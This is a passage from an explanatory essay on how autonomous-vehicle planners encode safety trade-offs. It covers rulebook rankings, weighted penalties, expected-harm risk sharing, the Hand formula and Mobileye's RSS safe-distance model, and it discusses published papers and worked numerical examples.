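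The problem is harder when no path satisfies every constraint. If a child steps out too late for the vehicle to stop, a planner that forbids all collisions finds no solution, although hard braking could make the impact much slower. Engineers therefore often soften the constraint by replacing *g*(*x*, *u*) ≤ 0 with *g*(*x*, *u*) ≤ *s*, where *s* ≥ 0 is the size of the violation, and adding a large penalty such as ρ*s*² to the objective being minimised. The planner can then always return a path, but violations are again weighed against the other terms in the objective.

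### Ranking safety above progress

Ranking the rules by importance is supposed to avoid having to set how much of one goal to trade for another. The planner compares two paths on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order.

If the objective ranks safety above progress, the vehicle behind the stationary van waits indefinitely. The planner compares delays only when two options carry equal risk, and here waiting adds no collision risk while overtaking adds one in a million. The vehicle would still wait if the added risk were one in a trillion, however long the delay. But if the planner also estimates a two-in-a-million chance that another driver will run into the back of the waiting vehicle, the same ranking makes it overtake at once. A tiny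 difference between two uncertain estimates can therefore reverse the decision.

Halder and colleagues give a numerical example of this sensitivity. A path with costs of 3.005 on the top rule and 100 on the next ranks above a path with costs of 3.006 and 2. An improvement of 0.001 on the top rule, which may be smaller than the sensor error, outweighs an improvement of 98 on the next.

### Rulebooks

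The best-known formal version of a ranking is in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, who worked at the self-driving company nuTonomy. This version has three components.

- A realisation is one complete way that events could unfold, including the movements of everyone in the scene. Ξ is the set of all realisations.
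- A rule is a function *r*: Ξ → ℝ₊ that measures violation. A value of 0 means full compliance, and larger values mean worse violations.
- A rulebook ⟨*R*, ≤⟩ is a finite set of rules *R* with a pre-order ≤, where *r* ≤ *r*′ means that *r*′ is at least as important as *r*.

A pre-order is a ranking that may contain ties and gaps. As *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains, one rule may outrank another, the two may be equivalent, or they may be incomparable, meaning that no ranking between them is specified.

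The order on rules induces an order on realisations. Realisation *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a more important rule *r*′ with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*). So *x* may do worse than *y* on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. If the rules form a single ranked list, this is the dictionary order again.

Censi and colleagues expect vehicles to break rules sometimes, so they choose carefully how to measure each violation. If a speed rule scores 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above it, a vehicle already doing 46 gets no further penalty for doing 90. They suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a vehicle still slows down when it cannot avoid an impact.

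One of their examples has four paths and an obstacle in the lane. The scores below use 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance.

| Path | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: the obstacle blocks it | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: passes close by, within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c: crosses the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d: crosses the boundary on a longer route | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

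Suppose avoiding blockage comes first, lane keeping and clearance come next with no order between them, and length comes last. Path *a* then ranks below all the others because it fails the top rule. Path *c* beats *d* because they differ only in length. But *b* and *c* are incomparable, since *b* fails on clearance and *c* on lane keeping. Censi and colleagues deliberately allow such unranked pairs, so that a regulator can fix the important priorities and let companies decide the rest. A company that puts lane keeping above clearance will prefer *b*, and one that does the opposite will prefer *c*. In planning experiments for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, swapping these two rules changed the path around a stationary vehicle in this way.

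### A parked car and its repairs

*Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (Collin, Bilka and colleagues, 2021) brought rulebooks into the safety process of ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction. That process starts from a description of what the vehicle should do, but nobody can list the right behaviour for every street scene. A rulebook can rank the possible paths in any scene. Engineers can then score simulated and real drives against it and look for more tests of the rules the vehicle breaks most often.

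Their worked example ranks three rules, from most to least important: keep clear of other objects, stay in the lane, and reach the goal in zero time. No trip can satisfy the last rule, but quicker trips violate it by fewer seconds. A parked car is ahead, and crossing the centre line is illegal. If the lane is wide, the vehicle moves over a little and passes. If the lane is narrow, the vehicle would have to come too close to the parked car or cross the line to pass. Both break a higher-ranked rule than arriving late does, so the vehicle "stops indefinitely".

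Collin and colleagues regard this as a logical result of the specification and ask whether the developers wanted it. If not, they suggest changing the measure, for example by letting the required clearance shrink as the vehicle slows. The vehicle might then creep past the parked car without violating any rule.

Engineers can also set a threshold below which a violation counts as zero. If the van's planner ignores risks under one in 100,000, waiting and overtaking count as equally safe, so the planner chooses the one with the shorter delay. The threshold works like the hard limit described above and has the same disadvantage, which is that the planner has no reason to reduce risks below it.

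Halder and colleagues use tolerance bands, which divide each cost into intervals and treat all values in one interval as equal. Exceeding a speed limit by half a kilometre per hour then counts the same as exceeding it by one, but exceeding it by ten is worse. Two paths with almost the same cost can still be treated as different if a boundary falls between them. In trials on 10,000 simplified random problems, finer bands brought the results closer to those of the strict ranking. But a planner with very fine bands is again sensitive to tiny differences, so somebody must decide how large a difference should matter.

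Engineers may instead give two rules equal rank and merge them into a single measure, such as *a* · *r*₁ + *b* · *r*₂. Doing this with delay and collision risk gives the same weighted sum as before, with its threshold of 60 million.

### When no path satisfies every rule

Early methods for planning with formal rules looked for a path that satisfied every rule and reported failure if there was none. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) proposed finding the path with the least serious violation instead, because a car in city traffic still needs a plan when no path satisfies every rule. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) also states that it is generally infeasible to guarantee that every rule will be satisfied under all conditions.

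Halder and colleagues use this as a fallback. An ordinary planner first looks for a path that obeys everything, and a second program may try to repair a path that fails. Only then does the minimum-violation planner choose among paths that break rules. In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision comes first, then making progress, then staying in the lane. After sorting the costs into bands, they score five paths in that order:

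- (0, 1, 1) for overtaking and returning to the lane;
- (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 3) for two paths that overtake without returning;
- (0, 5, 0) for keeping to the lane and making little progress;
- (1, 4, 0) for a collision.

The first path ranks higher. Collin and colleagues' vehicle stops at a similar obstruction because they ranked lane keeping above progress, the reverse of the order used here.

Because each path in the example breaks at least one rule, Halder and colleagues want a safety operator or an automated verification system to approve any manoeuvre that breaks a rule. Without approval, the vehicle should make a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. If nobody in the vehicle is watching the road, the operator would have to work remotely and respond quickly.

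### Turning a ranking back into numbers

Most optimisation software minimises a single number, so engineers often convert their rankings into weights after all. Once the scores fall into a few bands, this involves no loss. Halder and colleagues' example becomes

*s* = 32 · collision + 4 · progress + lane.

The five paths score 5, 6, 7, 20 and 48, in the same order as before. Each weight exceeds the largest possible total from the lower rules, so no combination of gains on those rules can outweigh a collision.

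Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) used a similar idea at NVIDIA in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their planner gives a path a reward for each rule it satisfies, and the rewards grow exponentially with the rule's importance. With three rules, the rewards are about 8.1, 4.0 and 2.0, so a path that satisfies only the top rule scores higher than one that satisfies only the other two. A small extra term for the degree of compliance ranks paths that satisfy the same rules. In simulation, the method could plan 7 to 10 times a second.

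The scheme scores a path mainly on whether it satisfies each rule, so it can favour the more severe crash when a collision is unavoidable. Suppose the vehicle can either swerve onto the shoulder and graze another car, or stay off the shoulder and hit that car at full speed. Both paths break the collision rule, but only the second satisfies the shoulder rule, so it earns the higher reward. A rulebook that measured the energy of the collision would favour the graze.

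*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner built at TORC Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary, that shows both the progress since 2021 and the drawbacks that remain. The planner puts safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency in four tiers, with penalty weights running from 100 million down to 1. Only the physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints. Collision avoidance is a soft constraint in the top tier, so a large enough gain in the lower tiers can still outweigh it. Because the planner squares each violation, small ones add very little penalty. Even at the top weight, a violation of 0.0001 adds only 1. The top tier also mixes square metres for collision distance with metres for the road edge, and the designers acknowledge that they did not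 deliberately balance the two.

After every cycle, the planner records how far it relaxed each constraint, so an engineer can look up what it gave up on a particular street. A single weighted score would not provide this detail. Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the planner in 150 simulated scenes from Waymo recordings. Its average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was within 0.04 percentage points of the recorded human drivers'. It did worse than the drivers on some rules, including by 2.3 points on the speed limit and 2.1 on staying within the drivable area. The simulator also gave the planner perfect knowledge of its surroundings, so the tests did not cover situations such as a child hidden behind a van.

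The planner scored 10.1 points lower on two further rules, which measure how closely a vehicle follows the human driver's recorded path. Hajieghrary and colleagues report these scores separately because a vehicle loses points for choosing a different path even if that path is just as good. Knox and colleagues had objected to rewards for lane-centring on similar grounds.

### Value judgments in the ranking

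A ranking needs no price for a collision, but somebody has to decide which collisions matter most. Censi and colleagues set up a case in which two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and the research car cannot stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit more slowly. When the rulebook ranked collisions for which the car was at fault above those that others caused, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. The second rulebook accepts a harder impact to keep the car free of blame. (How to share risk between people is a large question in its own right.)

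Censi and colleagues think national or global regulations based on public debate, not engineers, should settle the rules and priorities that concern safety and liability. They reported that nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Collin and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the time and resources needed to agree on rules and priorities.

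The 19 rules in *ScenicRules* can be ranked in more than 10³⁵ ways, so the paper ranks seven groups of rules instead, which users are expected to rearrange. An ambulance on duty, for instance, might rank progress above keeping to the correct side of the road. Small changes in a rule's wording can also change which path the rulebook prefers. Its preference changed for 69 pairs of paths when the test for being on the correct side used only the vehicle's centre instead of its whole outline.

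The *ScenicRules* rankings agreed with human judgments in about 81 per cent of comparisons from an earlier study, the Reasonable Crowd. That is a good result, given that people disagree with each other about the same scenes. But the designers had to leave out the rules on progress and comfort because of limitations in the data, so the figure does not measure agreement on how long a vehicle should wait behind a van.

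## How much risk may a manoeuvre impose, and on whom?

A planner that weighs collision risk against delay, or keeps the risk below a limit, needs a measure of that risk, usually expected harm. This is the probability of a collision multiplied by the injury it would cause, added up over everyone it might hurt. Suppose that overtaking a cyclist carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, which would seriously injure the cyclist one time in five and the passenger one time in a thousand. The expected harm is then 0.000001 × (0.2 + 0.001), or about one serious injury in five million overtakings. Almost all of this expected harm falls on the cyclist, although it is the passenger who arrives sooner.

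### Where the estimates come from

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner from the Technical University of Munich that estimates this harm for each road user on every path it considers. To find the collision probabilities, a neural network first predicts the most likely path of each pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle and surrounds it with a bell-shaped distribution of other possible positions. The planner then calculates how much of that distribution overlaps with the space its own vehicle would occupy.

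The injury estimate starts from how abruptly a collision would change each road user's speed. For road user 1 in a collision with road user 2, the change is

Δ*v*₁ = *m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) · √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² − 2*v*₁*v*₂ cos α),

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, and is going 5 metres per second faster, the cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3. The researchers used American crash records to fit a formula that converts this change into a probability of serious injury. It has separate coefficients for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age, sex and other personal characteristics.

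Both estimates can be badly wrong. In his doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) points out that the planner allows for uncertainty about what other people will do, but not for mistakes in detecting them or in locating its own vehicle. The bell-shaped distributions also spread beyond the road, so the probabilities for places a vehicle could reach add up to less than one, and the planner underestimates the chance of a collision. It also counts only the road users it has detected, so a child behind a double-parked van adds nothing to the expected harm unless engineers make the planner assume that somebody may be there.

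### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an American appeals court compared expected harm with the burden of avoiding it. A barge loaded with flour broke away from a pier in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore since the previous day, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. Judge Learned Hand wrote that this depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the resulting loss *L*, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner was negligent if *B* < *PL*. Hand concluded that the owner should have kept an attendant aboard during working hours.

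For a driver deciding whether to slow down, *P* is how much slowing would reduce the chance of harm. Suppose an autonomous vehicle slows from 25 to 15 miles per hour for 200 metres. The stretch takes about 30 seconds instead of 18, and if the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the extra 12 seconds cost about 7 cents. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the vehicle must slow down whenever doing so cuts the chance of a death by more than about 1 in 150 million.

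Slowing down would not be justified on most roads. There is a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads, so the chance of a death over 200 metres is roughly 1 in 700 million. Even if slowing down removed that risk entirely, the benefit would be worth less than 7 cents. The benefit is much larger beside the van. Suppose that a child runs out in front of one passing vehicle in 100,000, and that the child's chance of dying is two percentage points lower at 15 mph than at 25 mph. Slowing down then prevents one death in five million passes, which is worth $2 per pass, so the vehicle should slow down even if the engineers have overestimated the danger tenfold.

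### Objections to pricing care

Hand himself wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that care was the only factor people could ever estimate numerically, and that often they could not do even that. Developers of autonomous vehicles are better placed to estimate the factors, because they record near misses and can simulate the same street thousands of times. They still have little direct evidence about deaths, which are rare.

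Economists derive figures like the $10 million from what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The figure offends people who think a life has no price, but it is not a sum for which anyone has agreed to die. Engineers who use a weighted sum set such a price even if they never state it, but writing it down may hurt their company in court. In 1978 a California jury heard that Ford had declined to spend a few dollars per car on protecting the Pinto's fuel tank. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

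It is harder to answer the objection that the formula adds up gains and losses to different people as if they all belonged to one person. If the vehicle beside the school were a bus carrying 60 people instead of one passenger, slowing down would cost them $4 in total and still prevent only $2 of expected harm. The formula would therefore let the bus pass the van at 25 mph, although the child would be in the same danger as before. Defenders can reply that most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so over a lifetime they gain from whatever keeps the total cost low. This reply is weaker for young children and for people who cannot afford to ride in the vehicles.

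### A planner that shares out risk

The Munich planner addresses this objection by giving the distribution of risk a cost of its own. It sets aside paths whose risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level, then scores the rest on risk, comfort and mobility. The cost for risk is

*J*risk = *w*₁ · average risk + *w*₂ · inequality + *w*₃ · worst injury − *w*₁ · responsibility.

- Average risk is the sum of all road users' risks divided by their number.
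- Inequality is the average difference in risk between two road users.
- Worst injury is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least one. Geisslinger and colleagues take this idea of giving priority to the worst-off from the philosopher John Rawls.
- Responsibility is Σ *r*ᵢ*R*ᵢ, where *R*ᵢ is the risk to road user *i* and *r*ᵢ, which is always below 1, measures how far that road user created the danger. Subtracting it makes the planner less protective of a driver who runs a red light.

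The researchers give responsibility the same weight as average risk so that the planner never gains by endangering someone at fault. However, the printed formula divides only the sum of risks, not the responsibility sum, by the number of road users *n*, so the safeguard fails for anyone whose *r*ᵢ exceeds 1/*n*. Dividing both sums by *n* would fix this.

Geisslinger illustrates the sharing of risk with a vehicle driving between a truck and a cyclist. The following numbers are invented, in arbitrary units.

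| Position | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average risk | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer the cyclist | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Nearer the truck | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 1 |

Suppose that the worst possible injury is the same in both positions and nobody is at fault. If average risk and inequality have equal weight, the cost is 7 nearer the cyclist and 5.5 nearer the truck, so the vehicle moves towards the truck. If average risk has four times the weight of inequality, the costs are 16 and 19, and the vehicle moves towards the cyclist.

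The inequality term can favour a position that makes one person worse off and no one better off. Suppose a third position gives the passenger and the cyclist a risk of 5 each. With equal weights it scores only 5, which is lower and therefore better than both of the others, although driving near the cyclist would put the passenger at less risk and the cyclist at no more. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

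### Simulation results

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, many of them deliberately dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own vehicle, and a standard planner that ignored risk. The 100 highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower than under the selfish planner, while the 100 highest risks to the vehicle itself were similar. The injuries in simulated crashes differed less.

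For his dissertation, Geisslinger took the weights from an online survey of 247 people, most of them young German men. On average, respondents gave 53.5 per cent of the weight to average risk, 34.7 per cent to the worst injury and 11.7 per cent to equality. He then reran 2,000 scenes and added up the harm from all crashes, scoring each injury from 0 to 1.

| Planner | Own vehicle | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
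|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst injury only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all, even if only the risk to the vehicle's own occupants. Using the survey weights then more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists, but slightly increased the harm to the occupants. Minimising average risk alone protected pedestrians and cyclists about as well and did a little better overall, so the results give only weak support for adding the other principles. The equality planner came close to levelling down. Compared with the planner that minimised average risk, it increased the harm to its own occupants by 5.42 and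 reduced the total harm to everyone else by 0.08.

Differences of a few tenths may be due to chance, because there were few serious crashes. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the vehicle, so the researchers could not test the responsibility term.

### Principles that conflict

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises the published criticism as being that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

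The treatment of Rawls illustrates the first complaint. Rawls was concerned with the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's life prospects, whereas the planner looks for the worst injury on a two-second path. In the simulations, the planner that considered only the worst injury did almost as much harm as the one that ignored risk, because it disregarded how likely that injury was. The vehicle between the truck and the cyclist illustrates the second complaint, because minimising average risk would move it towards one side of the lane and equalising risk would move it towards the other.

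Geisslinger defends the mixture by arguing that any single principle gives unacceptable results in some situation. A weighted mixture could reproduce all nine answers given by about 81 per cent of his survey participants, but only about 7 per cent of random sets of answers. This suggests that people do combine the principles, which partly answers the charge of inconsistency but doesn't justify any particular weights. Participants disagreed widely, and Geisslinger acknowledges that an average of their answers is a compromise rather than a consensus.

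### Risk from the other driver's side

Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the Munich planner estimates everybody's risk from its own vehicle's point of view. A vehicle that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may correctly calculate that it has room to pull in, but the other driver, who has not seen it, faces a less predictable situation. A collision might also injure the two parties very differently.

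Their planner therefore estimates the risk of each possible collision twice, once from its own vehicle's perspective and once from that of the other road users. An egoistic version minimises the first estimate, an altruistic version minimises the second, and a collective version minimises their average. All three also try to follow a planned route at a planned speed. The researchers used 683 simulated scenes at T-junctions, merging lanes and an American highway. They ran each scene once with the egoistic version and three times with each of the others, for low, moderate and high uncertainty among other road users about what the vehicle would do.

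The collective planner exposed its own vehicle to 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk than the egoistic planner did, and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic planner had the worst overall results, because it put its own vehicle in much more danger without consistently reducing the risk to others much further. The collective planner made almost as much progress as the egoistic one, covering about 52 metres on average at the T-junctions. In one merging scene, it took a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they could not.

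These percentages are changes in calculated risk, not in injuries, and each is measured from a different baseline, so an 8 per cent increase for one party could outweigh a 20 per cent reduction for another. The other vehicles again did not react. The researchers also set other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models of how people predict what an autonomous vehicle will do are still rudimentary.

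### Trolley problems and cyclists

Public debate about sharing risk has concentrated on the much rarer kind of decision posed by the trolley problem, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In this problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Paulo and Kirchmair argue in a 2025 book that autonomous vehicles make such choices a matter for public regulation.

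*Enter Technico*, Hölzer's (2025) review of the book, describes how the book applies the philosophers' judgements to vehicles. Paulo and Kirchmair think a vehicle may swerve to avoid greater harm, but may not push an occupied microcar into the path of a runaway vehicle to save five pedestrians. Thomson likewise allowed diverting the trolley but not pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Hölzer replies that philosophers have never agreed on why the two cases differ, and that Thomson later gave up the view that a bystander may divert the trolley. He proposes that vehicles brake by default in a crash rather than swerve.

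Trolley problems also assume that outcomes are certain, while a planner has only probabilities. The Munich planner treats a dilemma as a moment when no path meets its requirements. It then ignores comfort and mobility and chooses the path with the lowest risk score. The weights that engineers chose for ordinary traffic therefore also determine which path it takes in an emergency.

Small differences also accumulate in ordinary traffic. A fleet might overtake a million cyclists a day. If leaving slightly less room added a 1-in-100-million chance of serious injury each time, three or four more cyclists would be seriously injured each year, though no single overtaking would look wrong. In Geisslinger's simulations, the selfish planner and the one with survey weights similarly chose paths that were hard to tell apart in any one scene, yet their totals for pedestrians and cyclists were 3.41 and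 1.50 respectively.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts about one of these ordinary decisions. An automated vehicle taking a commuter to an important meeting is behind a cyclist going at half the vehicle's speed. The oncoming lane is empty, but a double yellow line forbids crossing into it. Only one expert, a specialist in autonomous vehicle law, said explicitly that the vehicle should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake.

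The experts regarded safety as non-negotiable, but used it to argue both for overtaking the cyclist and for staying behind. Some thought overtaking could cause a collision. Others thought that following closely would distress the cyclist, or that holding up traffic would create other risks. Eighteen people are too few to establish what most experts think, but their answers show that putting safety first does not settle whether to overtake. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) offers one way to include such reasons in a planner. It combines scores for each stakeholder, using adjustable weights and a term that discourages ignoring anyone completely.

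### Choosing the acceptable risk

The maximum acceptable risk determines whether the Munich planner may overtake. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a vehicle follows a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. It overtakes when no limit is set, because the delay outweighs the risk in its cost function, but stays behind when the limit is 10⁻⁷. The planner measures harm as the probability of a serious injury, so this limit would allow about one serious injury in ten million manoeuvres if each were right at the limit.

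Geisslinger chose 10⁻⁷ only as an example, and his tests could not identify a correct value. With the survey weights, total harm fell from 15.21 without a limit to 12.00 with a limit of 10⁻⁵, then rose to 12.73 when he tightened the limit to 10⁻⁶. He attributes the rise to the simulated traffic, which did not brake for a vehicle that slowed or stopped. The effect of a limit can also depend on the planner. A planner that looked one second ahead instead of two could not properly assess the danger of overtaking, and might start a manoeuvre that the limit should have ruled out.

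A regulator that wanted to set a numerical limit on risk would also have to specify how to estimate that risk and whether the limit applied to each manoeuvre, each hour or each person. To apply Britain's draft principle against disproportionate risk to any group, the regulator would need a further limit on how unevenly the risk may fall.

Under the Hand formula, the limit on risk rises with the burden of avoiding it. The formula allows an avoidable 1-in-150-million chance of death to save one passenger 12 seconds, and a 1-in-15-million chance to save two minutes, but it has the fault shown by the bus example. Present-day human driving is another benchmark, though Geisslinger and colleagues expect the public to demand considerably more safety. They leave both the limit and the weights to a future social consensus. Until there is one, the developer has to choose a limit, and after a collision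 a jury can ask whether a reasonably careful company would have chosen a lower one.

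## Can reasonable care be written as a safe-distance formula?

A planner can respect a limit on risk only if somebody can estimate the risk, and the worst harms happen too rarely for anyone to estimate their risk by counting them. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a method that uses distances instead of accident probabilities. The three researchers, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, named it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS.

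"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues against proving safety by counting miles. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. An autonomous vehicle with the same rate would have more than a one-in-three chance of driving a million hours without one, so a clean record of that length proves little. To show that a vehicle was a thousand times safer than human drivers, a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles, and would have to start again whenever it changed the planning software.

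### Five rules from the duty of care

The duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care, cannot require a driver to make accidents impossible. A driver surrounded by other cars on a busy motorway cannot rule out being hit by one of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reason that careful drivers instead make assumptions about how badly other people might behave. The researchers treat a set of such assumptions as an interpretation of the duty of care. They want the interpretation to agree with how people understand the law, let the vehicle drive without blocking traffic, and be simple enough for engineers to prove that a vehicle complies.

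RSS starts from five rules:

1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in front of others recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Drive carefully where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

"Recklessly" and "carefully" are as open as "reasonable", so the mathematics has to give them content.

### The following distance

For the first rule, imagine that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond and, in the worst case, is still accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes until it stops. The gap was safe if the cars do not touch. The smallest safe gap is

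*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + ρ*a*)²/(2*b*min) − *v*f²/(2*b*max),

or zero if this is negative. The symbols mean:

- *d*: the gap between the rear car's front bumper and the front car's rear bumper
- *v*ᵣ and *v*f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ: the rear car's response time
- *a*: the most that the rear car might accelerate during the response time
- *b*min: the weakest braking to expect from the rear car once it responds
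- *b*max: the strongest braking to expect from the front car

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's stopping distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car also moves forward while it brakes.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour), with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s² and *b*max = 8 m/s². If engineers assume the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the gap is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 metres. If they assume 6 m/s², the third term falls to 21.3 and the gap to 15.0 metres. Other assumptions change the result as follows.

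| Change to the 25.7-metre case | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 15.0 m |
| Response time is 0.3 s instead of 0.5 | 20.9 m |
| Rear car does not accelerate while responding | 21.6 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 28.5 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 39.8 m |
| Rear car is on ice and brakes at only 1 m/s² | 121.7 m |

The 0.3-second response time comes from an example in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS. The example's other values are the same as in the 25.7-metre case.

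The formula gives the exact gap for any set of assumptions, but somebody has to judge which assumptions are reasonable. If a vehicle keeps the 15-metre gap but wet brakes slow it at only 4 m/s², it will hit the front car at about 9 metres per second, or 21 miles per hour, when that car makes an emergency stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high value of *b*max covers more cases but makes the vehicle drive very defensively. They want regulators to set the values, which could differ between human drivers and computers and between dry, wet and icy roads.

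Even with debatable values, the formula improves on time to collision, which many emergency braking systems use. A follow-up paper, *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018), considers a car doing 10 metres per second behind one doing 9.99. A system that brakes when the time to collision falls to two seconds does nothing until the cars are 2 centimetres apart. RSS requires a longer gap because it allows for the possibility that the front car brakes. Human drivers allow for this with the two-second rule, which gives 20 metres here and which Mobileye cites as the intuitive counterpart of its formula.

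### Dangerous situations and proper responses

Two cars can collide only if they are close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. This distance must leave a small margin between the cars even if both accelerate towards each other during the response time and then stop their sideways movement. A situation is dangerous only when both the lengthwise and sideways distances are too short. Cars in neighbouring lanes may therefore drive side by side, and cars in one lane may follow each other.

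Once a situation becomes dangerous, RSS prescribes a proper response that depends on which distance became too short last. If the rear car came too close, it must brake at *b*min or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than *b*max. If two cars side by side drifted too close, both must stop moving towards each other.

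At junctions, RSS gives one route priority over another, but a vehicle with priority may still have to brake. If a car is stuck in the junction when the light turns green for the cross traffic, an approaching vehicle with enough room to stop must do so. The fifth rule requires a vehicle to predict where a misbehaving road user will go if they carry on in the same way, and to brake or swerve if doing so would prevent a collision, provided that the manoeuvre respects its proper responses to everyone else.

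In this model, a driver who failed to make the proper response is responsible for the collision. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS has no explicit concept of causal responsibility and so cannot apportion it for past events. (Other researchers try to learn shares of responsibility from data.)

### Why nobody crashes if everyone complies

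Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that cars that always respond properly never collide. The proof for one car following another in a single lane is as follows.

1. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe.
2. The cars cannot touch without first coming too close, so the gap must shrink to exactly the safe distance before any collision.
3. From that moment the rear car responds properly and the front car brakes no harder than *b*max. The safe distance was calculated for the worst case of this behaviour, so the cars do not touch before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped.
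4. The situation is then the same as in step 1, and the argument repeats for as long as the cars drive.

With many cars on the road, each vehicle applies the argument to every other car separately. Each pairing limits the vehicle's acceleration, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all. This works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose responses that never conflict. If RSS also required drivers to speed up when a car approached fast from behind, a driver who also had a braking car in front would have contradictory instructions.

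The 2017 paper calls the result "utopia". That result depends on everyone complying, on nobody braking harder than assumed, and on sensors, brakes and software that work. *Vision Zero* therefore changes the claim to "utopia is (almost) possible". It supposes that hardware failures, sensing errors, software bugs and acts of god stop RSS from working in fewer than 1 per cent of dangerous situations, and concludes that RSS would prevent at least 99 per cent of accidents. The 1 per cent was estimated rather than measured. The paper also says that an autonomous vehicle that had an accident in one of every hundred dangerous situations would be very bad.

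### Brakes, sensors and other people

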